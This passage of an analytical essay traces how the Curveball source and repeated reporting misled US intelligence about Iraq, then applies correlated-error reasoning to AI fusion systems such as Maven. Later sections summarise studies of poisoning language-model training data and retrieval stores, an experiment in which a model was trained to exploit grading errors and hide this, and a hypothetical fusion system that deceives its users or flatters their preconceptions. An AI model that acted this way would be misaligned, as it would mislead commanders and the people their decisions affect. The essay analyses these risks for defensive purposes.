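Repetition probably helped too. The Silberman–Robb commission read articles from the President's Daily Brief, a morning intelligence summary, and found that "a daily drumbeat of reports on the same topic" looks like confirming evidence even when every report comes from one source. A reader who sees a new article on Iraqi germ trucks every few weeks can't easily tell that they all describe the same man's claims.

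A hundred reports from one man give analysts more chances to catch him contradicting himself, and DIA analysts did note inconsistencies in what Curveball had said. But a liar can keep his story consistent, so none of Curveball's later reports could show whether he had been lying from the start.

### What the agencies offered as corroboration

The second source, another Iraqi asylum seeker, reported in June 2001 that Iraq had biological weapons facilities on trailers at an armaments factory. Satellite photographs of the site showed no such facilities, and analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding them. He took back his story in October 2003, but the DIA never recalled or corrected his report.

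The third came from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. He said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories. But he described laboratories for research, not production, and did not know exactly what research they did. Even if he had been honest, his account would have supported only part of Curveball's story.

The fourth source reported fermentation units on trucks and railway cars, in a single report whose details remain classified.

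The agencies also had two undated handwritten notes about mobile fermentation, which UN inspectors had found in 1995 on the letterhead of an Iraqi state arms company. The notes were genuine evidence that Curveball did not control, but they showed only that Iraq had considered the idea, not that it had acted on it. American contractors tested the design he described and found that it worked, which showed only that such a plant was possible.

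Satellite photographs seemed more convincing. Analysts found the sites that Curveball had named, with buildings that could have housed the plants, and a CIA analyst told the Senate committee that this "looked like more corroboration to us at the time". The same analyst said that the photographs showed no sign of the plants themselves. One of the CIA officers who distrusted Curveball pointed out that such a match proved only that he had been to the place. A man who had worked there could describe the buildings whether or not they contained germ factories, so in Heuer's terms the evidence did little to distinguish a true account from a false one.

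Curveball had said that trailers drove in and out of a site called Djerf al-Naddaf along a particular path, but imagery showed a wall across it. Two foreign services pointed this out in 2001. The American analysts set it aside because it did not fit the rest of his information, and they speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. This was possible, since Iraq had deceived them before 1991. But the analysts were treating a building in the right place as support for Curveball and a wall in the wrong place as a trick by Iraq, so no photograph could have counted against him.

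The State Department analyst offered one reason for this. American specialists already expected biological weapons programmes to move from large fixed factories to small, mobile ones, so Curveball's story appealed to them, "like a built-in bias". If several analysts hold the same expectation, their agreement about a source partly reflects a shared bias.

### A fabricator's report that stayed in use

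The DIA had decided that the exile group's source was a fabricator before the October 2002 estimate cited him. The DIA officer who questioned him in early 2002 thought that someone had coached him and that he was embellishing, but the published report described him as reliable and mentioned that he had passed a lie-detector test. In April the CIA wrote that the DIA had stopped meeting him after four sessions. In May the DIA issued a fabrication notice warning that his information was unreliable and in some cases entirely invented.

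By July his claims were appearing in finished assessments again. The DIA had sent the notice but had not withdrawn the original report or attached the warning to it. An analyst who found the report in a database had to remember the notice and recognise that it referred to this source, whose identity was not always obvious from the text.

Colin Powell, the secretary of state, then used the man's information in his speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. A DIA official who knew about the fabrication notice attended the meetings on 2 and 3 February where officials reviewed the speech, but he did not object because he did not realise that the passage under discussion came from that source.

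The agencies had found that the source was lying and published that finding, but they kept no record of which assessments depended on him. This was a simpler failure than trusting a liar, and the commission noted that two years later they still had no electronic system for tracing a finished assessment back to its sources.

### Warnings that stopped before Powell

American officials had reasons to doubt Curveball almost from the beginning. In May 2000 a Defense Department biological weapons specialist on loan to the CIA met him to test whether he had been exposed to a germ agent, as his account of the accident implied. The test was inconclusive. Curveball had a severe hangover and spoke excellent English, though the Germans had given his lack of English as a reason for refusing a meeting. The specialist was the only American intelligence official to meet him before the war.

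In early 2001 the Germans reported that Curveball was "out of control" and that they could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service that received his reports told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, but added in the same message that it was inclined to believe much of what he reported.

The clearest warning came that autumn, when a senior CIA officer asked a German representative over lunch whether the Americans could talk to Curveball. By the officer's account, the German replied that Curveball had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that his service would deny saying so. The officer passed this on, but at the time he thought it was "no big deal". He assumed the agencies had other streams of reporting on mobile plants and could not imagine that Curveball was "it".

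His assumption was reasonable for someone reading an estimate that cited multiple sources, which made the miscounting dangerous. A reader who believed four sources supported the claim would not treat doubts about one of them as urgent.

In December one of his subordinates argued at a meeting that the agency should not rely on Curveball. She said that nobody had vetted him, that his information had improved over time, and that he had become less helpful after receiving the equivalent of a residence permit. The CIA's leading analyst on the subject replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The official who had called the meeting sided with the analyst, and told the commission that without Curveball they would have had one other human source "but not much more".

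On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany reported that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's information. On 4 February the specialist who had met Curveball objected by e-mail to using him as the "backbone" of the case. Powell spoke the next day, and according to the National Security Archive, his claim about biological weapons rested mainly on information the CIA had obtained indirectly from Curveball.

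The senior officer said that he had warned both Tenet and Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin, about these doubts shortly before the speech, but both men denied it. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form, but it was not confident that anyone had given him the details. It found no evidence that anyone had told Powell about the doubts.

Five senior German intelligence officials later told Drogin and Goetz of the Los Angeles Times that they had warned the Americans that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them. This is hard to reconcile with Curveball's story about the accident. The officials also had a reason to shift the blame, because their service had supplied the reports and allowed the Americans to use them publicly. The DIA had briefly given a similar account in December 2003, when it told the Senate committee that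 Curveball had never claimed that his project was used to produce biological agents. It retracted the statement a month later, and its author said he had misread some of the reports in his haste.

After the invasion, investigators in Iraq found that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began, and that travel records placed him abroad at the time of the supposed accident. In March 2004 the CIA finally questioned him, and he could not explain the wall. The CIA and DIA withdrew all his reports that May. The CIA thought he had lied to obtain permanent asylum. In 2011 he admitted inventing his story and said he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein.

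### The same mistake in other Iraqi evidence

The claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger rested mainly on three reports that the CIA received from a foreign service in late 2001 and early 2002. The CIA later concluded that the reports were based on forged documents and recalled all three. International inspectors had recognised the forgeries as soon as they saw copies. One document, for example, gave 7 July 2000 as a Wednesday, but it was a Friday. Most agencies had given the uranium story little weight, but the Energy Department used it to support its view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

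The error on chemical weapons was subtler, because the photographs were genuine. In spring and summer 2002, satellites photographed tanker trucks at Iraqi ammunition depots while other trucks were moving munitions. Analysts identified the tankers as decontamination vehicles, inferred that the munitions were chemical, and concluded that Iraq must have resumed production. But the same kind of truck could serve as a fire engine, which is also needed when moving ordinary ammunition. Photographing more depots could not correct this mistake, because the analysts would have interpreted each picture the same way.

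### What agreeing reports are worth

These cases suggest a calculation. Suppose that several sources answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether Iraq has mobile plants. Let h, the hit rate, be the chance that a source answers yes when the claim is true. Let f, the false-report rate, be the chance that a source answers yes when it is false. Let c be the chance that a shared fault makes every source answer yes regardless of the truth. Then n sources who all answer yes multiply the odds of the claim by:

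[c + (1 − c)hⁿ] / [c + (1 − c)fⁿ]

The top line is the chance of n yes answers if the claim is true. Either the fault is present, with probability c, and all the sources agree, or it is absent and all n sources independently get the right answer. The bottom line is the chance of those answers if the claim is false.

The table uses h = 0.8 and f = 0.2. These figures are invented, and so are the values of c.

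| Agreeing reports | No shared fault | 5% chance of a shared fault | 30% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 16 | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 64 | 9.3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 256 | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 3.0 | 1.3 |

With no shared fault, each report multiplies the odds by four, so three reports multiply them by 64. A 5% chance of a shared fault reduces this to about 9.3. The possible fault barely changes the probability of getting all three reports if the claim is true, which rises from 51.2% to 53.6%. If the claim is false, that probability rises from 0.8% to 5.8%, and the fault accounts for almost all of it. When honest sources rarely make the same mistake, even an unlikely common cause becomes the main way for all of them to be wrong.

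The fourth and fifth reports lower the support to 8.5 and then 7.2, even though both agree with the claim. Good sources fail to confirm a true claim one time in five, so five of them will all confirm it only about a third of the time, while a shared fault makes them all answer yes every time. Each additional yes therefore makes a fault more likely. If the claim began with even odds, the chance of a fault rises from 5% to 17% after three agreeing reports, 24% after five and about 50% after ten.

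### One report from outside the fault

Suppose a fourth source now answers no. He is as accurate as the others, and the fault cannot affect him. Imagine 10,000 situations like this, with the claim true in half of them.

The fault is present in 250 of the 5,000 true cases and 250 of the 5,000 false ones, and in all 500 the three sources answer yes. Without the fault, all three answer yes in 2,432 of the true cases but only 38 of the false ones. In total, all three answer yes in 2,970 cases, and the fault is present in 500 of them, or about 17%.

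The outside source answers no in a fifth of the true cases and four-fifths of the false ones. That leaves 50 true and 200 false cases with the fault, and about 486 true and 30 false cases without it. The fault is now present in 250 of the about 767 remaining cases, or 33%. The probability that the claim is true has fallen from 90% to 70%.

A single dissent has therefore doubled the estimated probability of a shared fault, although the dissenter knows nothing about how the other sources got their information. If the claim is false, a shared fault is a much better explanation than coincidence for why three fairly good sources all endorsed it.

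If the outside source had answered yes instead, the odds would have risen from 9.3 to 1 to about 37 to 1. A fourth yes from within the group lowers them to 8.5 to 1, so the source of the next report matters more than the number of reports already received.

If one of four sources who might share the fault answers no, the fault cannot be present, because it would have made him answer yes. The other three reports then regain their full value, and the odds become 64 divided by 4, or 16 to 1, which is higher than when only the three agreeing sources had reported. Disagreement can therefore make the sources' main claim more believable, unless a deceiver who knows this planted the contradictions.

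### Unanimity that is too good to be true

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed this effect in *Too good to be true*, with examples from archaeology, criminal justice and cryptography. In the archaeology example, a laboratory test identifies the clay of a Roman pot found in Britain as British or Italian, with a 30% error rate. But the makers of 1% of pots added the substance that the test detects, and these pots test as British 90% of the time wherever they were made. Confidence that the pot is British peaks after five British results in a row and then declines towards 50%, because a long run of such results probably means that the pot was treated.

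Their second example is a police line-up. They took error rates from an experiment in which 48% of witnesses failed to pick out the culprit when he was present. They then assumed a 1% chance that the police had arranged the line-up badly, in which case witnesses would pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he was guilty. If guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses could make guilt 95% certain. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 had this fault, ten unanimous witnesses would be weaker evidence than three.

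The paper connects this to a rule of ancient Jewish law that required judges to acquit a defendant if they unanimously found him guilty of a capital crime. Twenty-three judges heard most capital cases, and the calculation suggests that agreement among so many fallible people is a sign that something has gone wrong with the trial. The paper adds the caveat that real judges talk to each other, so their verdicts are not independent.

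The cryptographic example matches the bottom line of the formula exactly. To check whether a large number is prime, a computer can run a random test that wrongly accepts a non-prime number at most a quarter of the time. After k rounds, the chance of error should be at most 1 in 4ᵏ. But a stray memory error could alter the program so that it accepts every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of this at about 2.6 in 10 trillion for a program that stays in memory for a month. Designers commonly aim for an error rate more than 2⁸⁰ times smaller. After about 21 rounds, the memory fault is as likely as an error in the test itself, and further rounds on the same machine barely reduce the overall chance of error. The same limit would apply if one AI model interpreted every report.

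### Where the assumptions matter

The formula assumes that the fault always produces a yes. Gunn and colleagues' examples show that a fault that usually produces a yes has a similar effect. They also find that if faulty sources retain some connection to the truth, confidence falls as the fault becomes more likely but can eventually rise again, because a very large number of weak reports together still provide some evidence.

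It also assumes that the fault is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. This is reasonable for a badly run line-up but not for a deceiver, who mostly needs to control sources when he wants the target to believe something false. If the chance of a shared fault is 1% when the claim is true and 9% when it is false, three agreeing reports give odds of about 5 to 1, and from the twelfth report onwards agreement counts against the claim. In Operation Fortitude, where one controller ran several agents, enough matching reports would have put Germany in this position.

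The third assumption is that, when the fault is absent, the sources err independently. Curveball's reports violate this most obviously, since a hundred reports from one man all depend on whether he is honest. The other three sources were separate people, and the commission found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress or anyone else had directed Curveball. But at least one of the three was also seeking asylum, and people with the same incentive may tell the same kind of lie without meeting.

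The calculation also counts every source asked, including those who answered no, but intelligence services often do not collect negative answers. The exile group introduced its man to the DIA because he had a story to tell, and an Iraqi engineer who had never heard of mobile plants would have had no reason to volunteer a report. When only people with a positive answer come forward, unanimity is almost guaranteed, even without a shared fault, so it is much weaker evidence than the formula implies.

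### Varied evidence

The variety-of-evidence thesis, a related idea in the philosophy of science, holds that different kinds of evidence support a hypothesis better than the same amount of evidence of one kind. Gunn and colleagues link their argument to another idea from the field, the Duhem–Quine thesis, citing Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology*. The thesis holds that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because the result also depends on assumptions, such as that the apparatus works properly. Repeating the experiment with the same apparatus doesn't test that assumption, but using a different apparatus can.

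The formula supports the variety thesis, but with a limit. Suppose an analyst has one report from a group with a 5% chance of a shared fault, and can obtain either a second report from the group or one from a weak outside source, who answers yes 60% of the time when the claim is true and 40% when it is false. The group's second report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 2.2 and the outsider's by 1.5, so the group's report is the better choice. A third report from the group multiplies the odds by only about 1.25, so the outsider's is better. A fourth lowers the odds, so a report from any outside source that is even slightly accurate is worth more. Variety matters most when a service already has many reports, which is also when its analysts are least likely to feel they need a different kind.

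The photograph of the wall was the closest thing in the Curveball case to a contradicting report that did not depend on him. After the warnings of 2001 and 2002, an analyst could hardly have put the chance that Curveball was lying as low as 5%. Suppose the chance was 30% and the photograph was as reliable as the sources in the table. If the analyst started from even odds, Curveball's account would raise the probability of mobile plants to 66%, and the photograph would then lower it to 33%. If the analyst was already 80% sure that Iraq had such plants, the probability would rise to 89% and then fall to 66%. That analyst could still reasonably have thought the plants more likely than not, but only because of what he had believed before Curveball's account.

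## When one AI system reads every stream

Many people handled Curveball's reports, and at several points someone noticed a problem. Software now does a growing share of the work of reading intelligence. American forces use the Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and choose targets, and language models do part of its work. If such a system's output is usually sound but subtly biased, an agent's report, an intercept and a photograph can all reach an officer with the same error.

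### What Maven takes in and what its users see

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone video. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over. CSIS, a Washington research institute, reviewed unpublished Palantir documents for *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the fullest public description of the resulting platform. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and industry sources told CSIS that the number had since grown significantly. The data sources include satellite pictures, drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents. Defence officials say the system handles about six million pages of text a day (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

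Vision models, which are trained to recognise objects in pictures, search live video for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one on the user's map or screen. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* adds that blue outlines mark friendly forces and places that must not be attacked. The user can pick a target, compare the aircraft and weapons that another program proposes, order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

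The role of language models is less clear. Palantir's documents describe assistants that answer questions about uploaded files, and tools that let users build their own functions. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025, said that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and can search thousands of detections from the vision models for patterns over time. Press accounts describe a larger role. Ubiratã Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*, a Brazilian report of the BBC's findings, says that analysts fed satellite pictures and drone footage to language models, which helped identify targets and wrote summaries that went up the chain of command. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) says that the language model ranked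 targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said in September 2026 that Maven had more than 100,000 users, twice as many as in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The users work for the Joint Staff, the regional commands, the intelligence agencies and the individual services. NATO has its own version. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves.

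Maven therefore uses many models behind one screen rather than a single AI that reads everything. But the models read each other's output, and until 2026 one company's model, Anthropic's Claude, did the language work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". The Pentagon then fell out with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported the plan to replace Claude, and Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, has since said on television that the replacement is complete. He names models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as the successors in Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. An analyst or a piece of software may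 pick just one of these models for each job, so having four suppliers doesn't mean that four models read each report.

Using one AI system to read every stream saves labor and replaces older systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time getting the data together. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people with Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems (ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*). These savings also remove most of the people, and several of the systems, that might have made different mistakes.

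### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a missile strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead, most of them children. The American target record still listed the building as a military site, though nobody had deceived the Americans about it. The building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, but a wall built between 2013 and 2016 had separated the two.

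An intelligence analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual updates. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting its entry.

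Sources disagree about how much Maven was to blame for the Minab school strike. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on the system to identify its top-priority targets. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who blame people and out-of-date data. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, citing Bloomberg, reports that investigators found some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data, and Sankar calls Bloomberg's account inaccurate. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that no reporting has shown that an AI system decided on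 the attack.

The case provides evidence both for and against the claim about separate streams. The satellites had photographed the wall, a playground and separate entrances, and the school had a public website, so there was plenty of evidence that no enemy controlled. But nobody combined it with the target record. A fusion system that had read the 2019 note could have saved the school, so in this respect the streams were too separate. If Bloomberg's sources are right, however, the single screen also falsely reassured its users. An officer who sees a map symbol, a place in a ranking and a paragraph of legal reasoning may count three supports for a target when all three rest on one outdated entry.

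### How the streams lose their independence

In an invented case where the entries are fresh, a service wants to know whether missile launchers have reached a Russian depot. It has an intercepted telephone call, a written report from an agent, and drone footage of a long trailer under canvas. The equipment that arrived is a generator, but the caller and the agent both use the Russian word *ustanovka*, which can mean a launcher or any piece of installed equipment.

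If three offices handle these items, each has its own chance to avoid the mistake. The translator of the call may well write "launcher". The agent's handler may ask him what the thing looked like. The imagery analyst, who has read neither text, may measure the trailer and find it too short.

When one model does all the work, it translates both texts. If its training makes it lean towards "launcher", it will probably choose that word both times, and two people who have never met will appear to have used the same unambiguous English word. The model then writes summaries. The agent had mentioned that the thing hummed all night, which makes no sense for a launcher. But a summary has to leave something out, and the model is likely to omit an odd detail with no obvious bearing. That would remove the one remark that could have contradicted the translation.

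The model also has to determine which reports concern the same object. It links the call, the agent's report and the trailer, although they may describe three deliveries on different days. The CIA's analysts tentatively linked two convoys in Cuba, but they treated the link as a reason to send an aircraft. If the model processes the texts before it describes the footage, they bias its description toward a launcher, much as a photograph might have influenced an editor in Hut 3 who was correcting a decrypt.

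Ranking determines which reports a person sees. If the system puts the reports that fit the emerging picture at the top, a message from the depot's electrician about his new generator may sit several hundred places down. Finally, the system combines the remaining reports and writes that three sources indicate launchers. If it stores that conclusion with its evidence, it may retrieve it the next week and count it as a fourth source.

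The number of reports can also grow within one channel. If a vision model labels the trailer a launcher in 400 frames of video, a language model that looks for patterns in detections receives 400 detections that all come from one error. A person could also mistake repetition for corroboration, as readers of the daily articles on Iraqi germ trucks probably did, but a person who had watched the video would remember seeing only one trailer.

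Spot checks may not reveal such a lean. Suppose that one report in 50 contains the ambiguous word and that the model misreads half of those. Its error rate is then 1%, which most users would consider excellent. A reviewer who checks 50 reports at random has about a 60% chance of finding no errors, and a single error would look like an isolated slip. Yet every report about launchers at the depot may contain the word. By the formula used for Curveball, even a small chance of such a shared error removes most of the value of agreement.

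An AI system that reads every stream can compare material that separate offices held in the earlier cases. Software with access to all the Abwehr's files might have detected that JOSEPHINE's reports repeated phrases from older ones, and at Pokhran it could have connected the bulldozers with the party manifesto. The problem arises when the system rewrites its inputs and users still treat them as independent sources.

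### A systematic mistake

A fusion system could be subtly wrong because of an ordinary systematic mistake, tampering by an adversary, or its own pursuit of goals its users did not set. Experiments have shown that all three can happen with language models. The public record of military use includes misidentified objects and stale data, but no known case of an adversary corrupting a fusion system or of a system pursuing its own goals.

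The military evidence on AI mistakes is old and coarse. According to Military Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The models have probably improved since. Accuracy figures also don't show whether the misses are scattered or all of one kind, which matters most here.

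Engineers have long hoped to avoid systematic mistakes by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple missile-defence problem, deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million test inputs. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs two or more failed together, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes in the same places.

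Companies train their language models on overlapping collections of text, often with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as one would expect. More worryingly, the larger and more accurate models made highly similar errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. These were test questions, not intelligence reports, and nobody has published the same comparison for models on classified networks. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that Maven's change from one supplier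 to four has given it four independent readers.

Another weakness appears when sources conflict. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models contradictory statements attributed to different sources. The models tended, reasonably, to prefer a government or a newspaper to a private person or a social media post. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse that preference. A hundred reports from one informant would involve far more repetition than the experiment did. The experiment used invented facts and short passages, so the size of the effect in a working system is unknown, but an effect in this direction would help a deceiver.

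### Tampering by an adversary

An adversary can corrupt a model before anyone installs it. The language models in military systems learn largely from public text, which anybody can add to. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), whose training text included documents linking a trigger phrase to gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to implant the link at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred did not work reliably. Developers had tended to assume that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training text, which would be impractical with hundreds of billions of words.

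An analyst would notice gibberish at once. The experiment shows that a small amount of text can plant a simple response, but it doesn't show that the same amount would make a model understate the strength of one country's army. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and companies filter their training text and train their models further afterwards. Still, the result means that scale alone can't be relied on to protect a model.

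An attacker can also deceive the system through the material it reads while at work. Many systems answer a question by searching a store of documents and giving the best matches to a language model. Zou, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, planted false texts in such stores. With five texts for each target question, in a collection of millions, they got the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. Each text had to rank as relevant in the search and then lead the model to the false answer.

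Most organisations start their defence by keeping out documents from strangers, but an intelligence service can't, because its job includes collecting the enemy's documents. The enemy can therefore get text into the system without access to the service's computers, by writing it and letting the service intercept it. Something similar already happens with images, if the tyres on Russian bombers are there to confuse image-matching software. Earlier deceivers had to write a report that a German officer would believe. Deceivers can now also write one that no person would find convincing but that a machine ranks first.

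### Ends that the users did not set

Developers train a model partly by rewarding answers that people or other programs rate highly, so the model may learn a different goal from the one they intended. In a fusion system, the most ordinary example would be a model that had learned to produce assessments its readers approve of. It would give a commander who expected an attack in the north slightly more reasons to expect one there. Its output would be well written and mostly true, but it would reinforce its readers' preconceptions, which Heuer thought were the safest basis for a deception.

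*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tests whether investigators can find a model's hidden aim. The researchers trained a model to exploit known errors in the programs that grade its answers, and to keep quiet about it. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong, because the graders supposedly liked that. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send it questions and read the answers, did not.

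An officer at a Maven terminal is in the same position as the fourth team, but with less time and no reason to suspect anything. However, the researchers deliberately gave the model its objective, so the experiment doesn't show how often such objectives arise by accident. The model's aim was also simple, and it had nothing to gain from the outcome of a war.

### Compared with the deceivers of 1944

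The three causes differ from each other, and from the British officers who ran GARBO and BRUTUS, in how much they control, what they learn about the victim, and what they want.

| | Control | Feedback | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| British controllers, 1944 | The agents' reports, some radio traffic and dummies | Decrypted German messages and the agents' questionnaires | To keep German divisions away from Normandy |
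| Systematic mistake | Every report that touches the fault | None | None |
| Adversary who tampers | The texts he plants, or the model's response to a chosen subject | What he can see the victim do | A particular false belief |
| System with ends of its own | The wording, ranking and combination of everything it reads | Its users' questions, corrections and decisions | Whatever its training left it with |

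Unlike a deceiver, a mere fault does not adapt to its victim. If the Germans had got clear photographs of Kent, Hesketh's section would have changed its story within days. A model that mistakes generators for launchers will keep doing so after its users start measuring trailers, so the same test will catch it every time. It will make the same mistake whether or not anyone is checking. Its errors also serve nobody's purpose, so some will be absurd or harmless and may reveal the fault.

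Of the historical figures, such a model most resembles OSTRO, who invented reports that were not part of any plan. The British still took those reports into account in the V-1 deception, and an enemy who learns how a fusion system errs could likewise use its unintended errors in a deliberate deception. He might learn them by buying a similar commercial model, or by noticing which of his lorries the other side bombs. India exploited the limits of American satellites in a similar way after Ambassador Wisner showed its officials a photograph.

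An adversary who poisons training data has to act months or years ahead. The response he plants in the model is fixed at training and may vanish if the victim switches to another model. The Fortitude staff, by contrast, wrote their messages day by day and could drop a lie that the Germans doubted. An adversary who plants documents for the system to find while it is working can also revise them as often as he likes, but he still needs to know what the victim concluded. Without decrypts, he may have to infer this from troop movements, which is slow and unreliable.

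A fusion system that deceived its users to pursue its own goals would have better feedback than the British had when they deceived the Germans in 1944. GARBO's controllers had to guess from a questionnaire what worried Berlin, whereas a fusion system learns its users' concerns directly from their questions. It may also receive the reports that contradict its deception and control their interpretation, while the British could not control how the Germans read their own photographs.

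A fusion system that deceived its users would lack an advantage the British had. Patton's army group did not exist, so the Germans had no underlying records to check GARBO's messages against. A fusion system rewrites reports but normally leaves the originals in the store, where anyone with access could compare them with its summaries. But reading Maven's daily six million pages would take 12,000 people at 500 pages a day each. The system might also have to keep its false account consistent across thousands of separate conversations, as Hesketh's daily plan did for the British. None of the laboratory evidence above shows a model doing that over months.

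### Software against feints in the RAID wargames

Fusion software may still be better than people at noticing deliberate deception. RAID, a programme that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran from 2004 to 2008, tested this directly. It was meant to predict an enemy's moves in city fighting and recognise his deceptions. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes the first two experiments, both in 2005.

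Retired and serving soldiers played out simulated battles of about two hours each. The friendly side had 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles. The insurgents had 20 teams, run by five experienced players who could do as they liked. The friendly commander fought each battle twice, some days apart, once with four experienced staff officers estimating what the enemy would do and once with the software doing it. The insurgents' players did not know which they were facing and said in interviews afterwards that they had not been able to tell.

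The players knowingly attempted nine feints. The software identified four and the human staff three, a difference that Ownby and Kott say is not statistically significant. These counts leave out false alarms and don't show whether the software and the staff caught the same feints. The overlap would matter more than which of them caught more. If they caught entirely different feints, together they found seven of the nine. If the staff's three were among the software's four, both missed the other five.

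The software did somewhat better on the battles as a whole. Commanders who used it scored higher in 11 of 18 pairs, though chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in four. In the second experiment, the average scores were 75.5 for the software and 72.3 for the staff, with a standard deviation of 10.

The conditions also made the task easier for both. Each side knew the location, strength and movement of every unit, so the only deception left was a feint. Ownby and Kott say they chose this to keep the problem manageable while the software was immature. The test therefore doesn't show how the software would cope with a double agent like GARBO.

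Later experiments were harder. Kott (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, describes battles in which the friendly side began with information on only about a fifth to a quarter of the enemy and had to infer the rest from partial and sometimes inaccurate sightings. The experimenters scored each estimate by drawing circles around every place it put an enemy unit and widening them until they contained half of the real units. Circles of 76 metres or less were enough for 60% of the software's estimates, while the same share of the staff's estimates needed up to 115 metres. This is a real advantage, but Kott acknowledges that the measure considers only the better half of each estimate. It would leave out a team hidden for an ambush far from where anyone expects it.

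Kott's main argument is that such a system shouldn't be tested only by comparing its estimate with the truth, because the error depends on the observers and the deceiver as well as the software. A system that passes against a clumsy enemy may fail against a clever one. He proposes giving the same information to the software and to a recognised standard, such as a team of experts, and checking whether the software's error is at least as small as theirs. This is a fair comparison, but it can't detect a fault that the software and the experts share. If a feint draws both their estimates 300 metres away from the enemy's main force, their errors are equal and the software passes.

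The method also assumes that the software and the experts will never reach very different estimates from the same distorted information, an assumption Kott calls reasonable. A deceiver who targets the software specifically would violate this assumption, for instance with a text written for a search program or with a few dozen tyres. The people playing insurgents in RAID couldn't try this because they didn't know when they were fighting a machine, but an army that has faced Maven for months does know.

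## Keeping streams separate when machines process them

An intelligence service with millions of pages to read each day will keep using software like Maven, but it can decide where the software may combine streams. It can keep them separate at four stages: collection, first reading, assessment and delivery to the commander.

At collection, the service uses agents, aircrews and interceptors who don't know what the others have found. This protects it against one lying agent or one blind sensor, but not against an enemy who feeds false information into several channels at once, as the British did to the Germans in 1944, or against an office that sends every collector the same leading question.

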